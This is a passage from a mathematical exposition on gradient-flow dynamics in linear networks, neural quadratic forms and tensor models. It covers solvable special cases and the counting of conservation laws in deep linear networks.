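$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=\begin{pmatrix}0&E^\top\\E&0\end{pmatrix}Q .$$

The weights appear on the right-hand side both as the factor $Q$ and inside the residual $E$. If $E$ were a known function of time, the equation would be linear. With $N$ weight matrices, the velocity of each matrix contains the product of the other $N-1$, so for $N \ge 3$ the equations would be nonlinear even if $E$ were known.

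How much the symmetry helps depends on how the residual $E$ changes during training. If the data lie on a line and there is one output, $E$ changes in size but not direction. A single rescaling of time can then absorb the change, and a matrix exponential gives the weights. With several modes, $E$ usually changes direction as the network learns some modes before others, and rescaling time is no longer enough.

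The matrix $X=QQ^\top$ contains the network's function. The linear structure still makes the derivative of $X$ a polynomial of degree two in the entries of $X$, whatever the data. With white inputs and an imbalance $\lambda I$, the quadratic part reduces to $-X^2$, and the equation becomes a matrix Riccati equation. The conservation law keeps the imbalance in the form that this simplification requires, rather than reducing the problem to one dimension as in the usual explanation.

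### Where linearity is not enough

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, study all models of the form

$$f(x)=\operatorname{Tr}\left[QQ^\top A(x)\right],$$

where each column of $Q$ contains the weights of one neuron, and $A(x)$ is a symmetric matrix that depends on the input and the architecture. A linear network with one hidden layer and one output has exactly this form. Its $A(x)$ contains $x/2$ in the two off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere.

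They prove that many nonlinear layers, including convolutions and attention (which transformers use to combine information from different positions), also approach this form when their weights are small. In their simulations, four kinds of layer followed the quadratic approximation closely when the starting weights had a scale of 0.01, but departed from it at a scale of 0.2. A linear network with two or more hidden layers does not fit this form, because its output has no second-order terms in the weights.

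Gradient flow is linear in $Q$ for all these models if the residuals are given. Ziyin and colleagues still state that there is no general solution, and they solve four special cases.

| Condition on the matrices $A(x)$ | Solution |
|---|---|
| All are multiples of one matrix | weights explicit in one clock, time as an integral |
| The product of any two different ones is zero | one clock for each example, time as an integral for each |
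| They commute, and their eigenvalues are uncorrelated over the examples | one logistic curve for each feature |
| Isotropic | matrix Riccati formula for $QQ^\top$ |

The first case shows that even a linear gradient and a single clock do not guarantee an explicit solution. Suppose that the output is $a^2+2b^2$, the target is $s$ and the loss is half the squared error. With the usual clock, $a=a_0e^{2\tau}$ and $b=b_0e^{4\tau}$. The variable $y=e^{4\tau}$ obeys

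$$\frac{dy}{dt}=4y\left(s-a_0^2\,y-2b_0^2\,y^2\right).$$

The right-hand side is cubic, so the time is a sum of three logarithms, which usually can't be inverted explicitly. The output $ab$ avoids this because its matrix as a quadratic form has eigenvalues $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, which lead to the quadratic equation for a single mode. Xu and Ziyin's model has the same two eigenvalues at any width, and the rest are zero.

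When the matrices $A(x)$ commute, a rotation makes them all diagonal. The diagonal entries $z_k$ of $QQ^\top$ in these coordinates then obey

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt}=z_k\Big(r_k-\sum_jC_{kj}z_j\Big).$$

This is the generalized Lotka–Volterra equation from ecology, where $z_k$ is the abundance of a species and $C_{kj}$ describes how species compete or cooperate. Ziyin and colleagues point out that it has no analytic solution in general. For example, in a diagonal linear network with output $\frac14\sum_kx_ku_k^2$, $C$ is proportional to the correlation matrix of the inputs. Each $z_k$ follows its own logistic curve if the inputs are uncorrelated, but the equations remain coupled if the inputs are correlated, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

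The isotropic case requires the different entries of $A(x)$ to be uncorrelated over the examples, with the mean square of each diagonal entry twice that of each off-diagonal one, but it does not need commuting matrices. The solution then holds for every starting $Q$, with no balance condition. Linear networks with separate layers cannot meet this requirement because the diagonal blocks of their $A(x)$ are always zero. Balanced weights, with $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top$, make up for this. Multiplying $Q$ by the diagonal blocks of $QQ^\top$ then gives the same result as multiplying it by the off-diagonal blocks, so the missing diagonal term equals the off-diagonal term that is present.

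### More factors in a tensor model

Yarotsky and colleagues vary the number of factors without stacking matrices. Their model approximates a tensor of order $\nu$, an array of numbers with $\nu$ indices, by a sum of $H$ terms, each a product of $\nu$ vectors. For $\nu=2$, the sum is a product of two matrices. If every vector has only one entry and $H=1$, the model is a chain of $\nu$ weights. The target is the identity tensor, whose entries are 1 where all indices are equal and 0 elsewhere.

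Yarotsky and colleagues write the average loss as a power series in time. They represent the coefficients with graphs that have one edge for each weight in a product, and only some of these graphs matter when the model is very large. To sum the terms from those graphs, they convert the series into a partial differential equation, which they can solve in several cases.

The way the graphs grow shows the special role of two factors. Each further time derivative joins another graph to the existing ones, and joining the graph that represents the target adds $\nu-2$ edges. In the matrix case, where $\nu=2$, this adds none, because the target's part of the gradient is linear in the weights and so does not raise the degree of a polynomial. For a tensor of order four, each such step adds two.

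Their average loss curve for two tied factors holds regardless of how fast the matrix size and the number of terms grow relative to each other. The identity target makes this easier because each eigenvalue of $WW^\top$ follows its own logistic curve, which leaves only the average over random starts to compute. For an order-four tensor, they found an analytic solution only for gradient ascent, which increases the loss.

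They also derive explicit solutions for training towards a zero target. A balanced chain shows why this case is simpler. With $s=0$, each weight obeys $dw/dt=-w^{2N-1}$, so for two or more factors

$$w(t)=\left[w_0^{-(2N-2)}+(2N-2)\,t\right]^{-\frac{1}{2N-2}} .$$

A nonzero target adds the term $sw^{N-1}$, and with three or more factors the solution is then known only in implicit form. These results reflect the reach of current methods and do not prove that the unsolved cases have no explicit solution.

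### Counting the laws of deep linear networks

For deep linear networks, even the number of conservation laws is unknown. Consider $N$ square matrices of size $d\times d$ whose product is invertible. We can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse at each of the $N-1$ places between neighboring matrices without changing the product, which gives $(N-1)d^2$ independent symmetries. Since there cannot be more laws than symmetries, Nguyen and Montúfar conclude that there are at most $(N-1)d^2$ independent laws.

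The known conserved quantities are the entries of the imbalance matrices of neighboring layers. Each imbalance matrix is symmetric, so it contributes $d(d+1)/2$ conserved quantities, and all of these are independent because the weight matrices are invertible.

| Matrices $N$ | Size $d$ | Weights | Known laws | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
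| 3 | 10 | 300 | 110 | 200 |

For $d=1$ the two numbers agree, so a chain of single weights has no laws other than its imbalances. For two matrices, Marcotte and colleagues proved that the lower number is correct. No such proof exists for three or more matrices with $d\geq2$. A complete count would not settle whether deep linear networks are solvable, because the count for the three-weight chain is complete and its time course still has no explicit formula.

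Marcotte and colleagues' method works for two matrices because the gradients are linear in the weights. The Lie bracket of two linear directions of motion is also linear, and the calculation ends after one round. With three or more matrices, the directions are polynomials of higher degree. Brackets can raise the degree further, so new directions could keep appearing.

Marcotte and colleagues instead used a computer to add brackets until the number of independent directions stopped growing. They tested 50 random linear networks with two to five layers of weights and widths between two and six, and found no laws beyond the known ones. This is good evidence that the list is complete for small networks, but not a proof for all sizes.

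Another method, from Nguyen and Montúfar, derives the laws of a network from those of its parts. It works only if the function of the whole network determines the function of every part. Matrix products don't meet this condition, because $W_2W_1$ does not determine $W_2$ and $W_1$ separately.

For many deep networks with activations of the form $z^r$, Nguyen and Montúfar obtain a complete list of conservation laws by comparing laws with symmetries. These activations prevent the network from mixing its neurons, so near typical weights rescaling is the only continuous symmetry. Each hidden neuron has one such symmetry, which gives one law. The sum of the neuron's squared input weights and squared bias (a constant added to its input), minus $r$ times the sum of its squared output weights, stays constant. There cannot be more laws than symmetries, so there are no others. The same comparison does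 not give a complete list for deep linear networks, because their additional symmetries need not give laws.
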